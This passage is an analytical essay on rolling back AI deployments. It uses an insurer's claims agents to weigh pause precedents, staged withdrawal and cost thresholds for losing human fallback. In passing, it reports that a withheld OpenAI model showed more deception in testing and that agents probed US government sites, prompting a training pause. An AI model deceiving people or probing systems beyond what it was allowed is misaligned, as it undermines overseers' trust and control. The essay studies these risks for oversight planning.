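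The newest version of an unsafe AI system is not necessarily a safer replacement. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of how well it follows people's intentions and showed more deception.

An insurer should test a repaired agent on the kind of claim it got wrong. For example, if the agent still made errors in 10% of burst-pipe claims, a sample of 30 would contain no errors only about 4% of the time. The insurer should also test other kinds of claim, because a repair can introduce new faults.

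### Withdrawals so far

Companies have withdrawn AI models quickly when few people depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and that Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. They worry that companies will hesitate more once customers have built a model into their products. Holding back an unreleased model is easier still, because no customer has to change anything. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

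OpenAI's pause is a closer comparison, because the company was also withdrawing the models from its own work. It stopped the affected training run on 20 September 2026 and resumed on 1 October, which it counts as an 11-day pause. The wider pause may have been shorter, since Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it began hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, about six days before work resumed. This was the company's second halt in three months, and OpenAI said it expected to pause again.

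The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with software tools, which, read literally, could include customers' agents. OpenAI later said it had resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. This suggests that customers kept their access, but doesn't settle the question. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, but because demand for GPT-6 Astra had strained its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

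OpenAI could let training wait, and it had engineers who could work on the fault full time. A claims department can't suspend house fire claims for 11 days. These cases are good evidence that AI companies can stop a model within hours or days, but little evidence of what happens when an organisation has to give an agent's work back to people. The employers that restored customer service jobs are a closer comparison, though none faced an emergency.

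### Whether deployment becomes irreversible

An insurer that has dismissed most of its handlers may be able to hire and train replacements. Under the decision rule, however, it has no financial reason to do so once running without the AI costs more than its share of the harm. For the firm that bears 30% of a £50 million harm, this point comes at £15 million. Above that cost, no evidence of danger will persuade the insurer to withdraw the AI.

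The opposing view is that losing the manual fallback makes a rollback slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The Finnish accounting firm and the Fogbank engineers both recovered, though it took them years. In the earlier example, the larger insurer could get back to handling 60% of its claims in about seven months.

The disagreement over whether an AI deployment can be rolled back is mostly about how long it takes. A seven-month rollback is possible, but it doesn't protect customers whose claims arrive in the meantime. If a fault harms customers at a rate of £1 million a week, leaving the agents running for those seven months would do about £30 million of damage.

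The insurer could also withdraw the agents in stages. Its staff could handle 17% of claims on the first day, so it could take the agents off their most dangerous work at once and recruit for the rest. If that work accounted for 80% of the harm, the damage over seven months would fall from £30 million to about £6 million. This option is the best reason to doubt that losing some fallback makes a deployment irreversible, but it requires keeping at least a small team.

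Even an insurer with very few handlers can also drop a faulty model easily if a second model doesn't share the fault. Irreversibility is therefore a smaller danger for any one model than for the use of AI as a whole. It becomes serious when every available model might have the same fault and the rest of the industry has also stopped training people, because the insurer then can't buy a replacement or hire people to do the work.

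The cost of going back to manual handling also changes over time. As an insurer gives its AI agents more claims, the harm they could do and the cost of replacing them both grow, so the threshold for withdrawal may hardly move. When human handlers leave or forget the work, only the cost grows, so the threshold rises. An insurer can watch for this by recalculating the threshold after each drill. If it rises from 2% to 10% in a year, the insurer is losing its ability to go back, even if its agents have performed perfectly.
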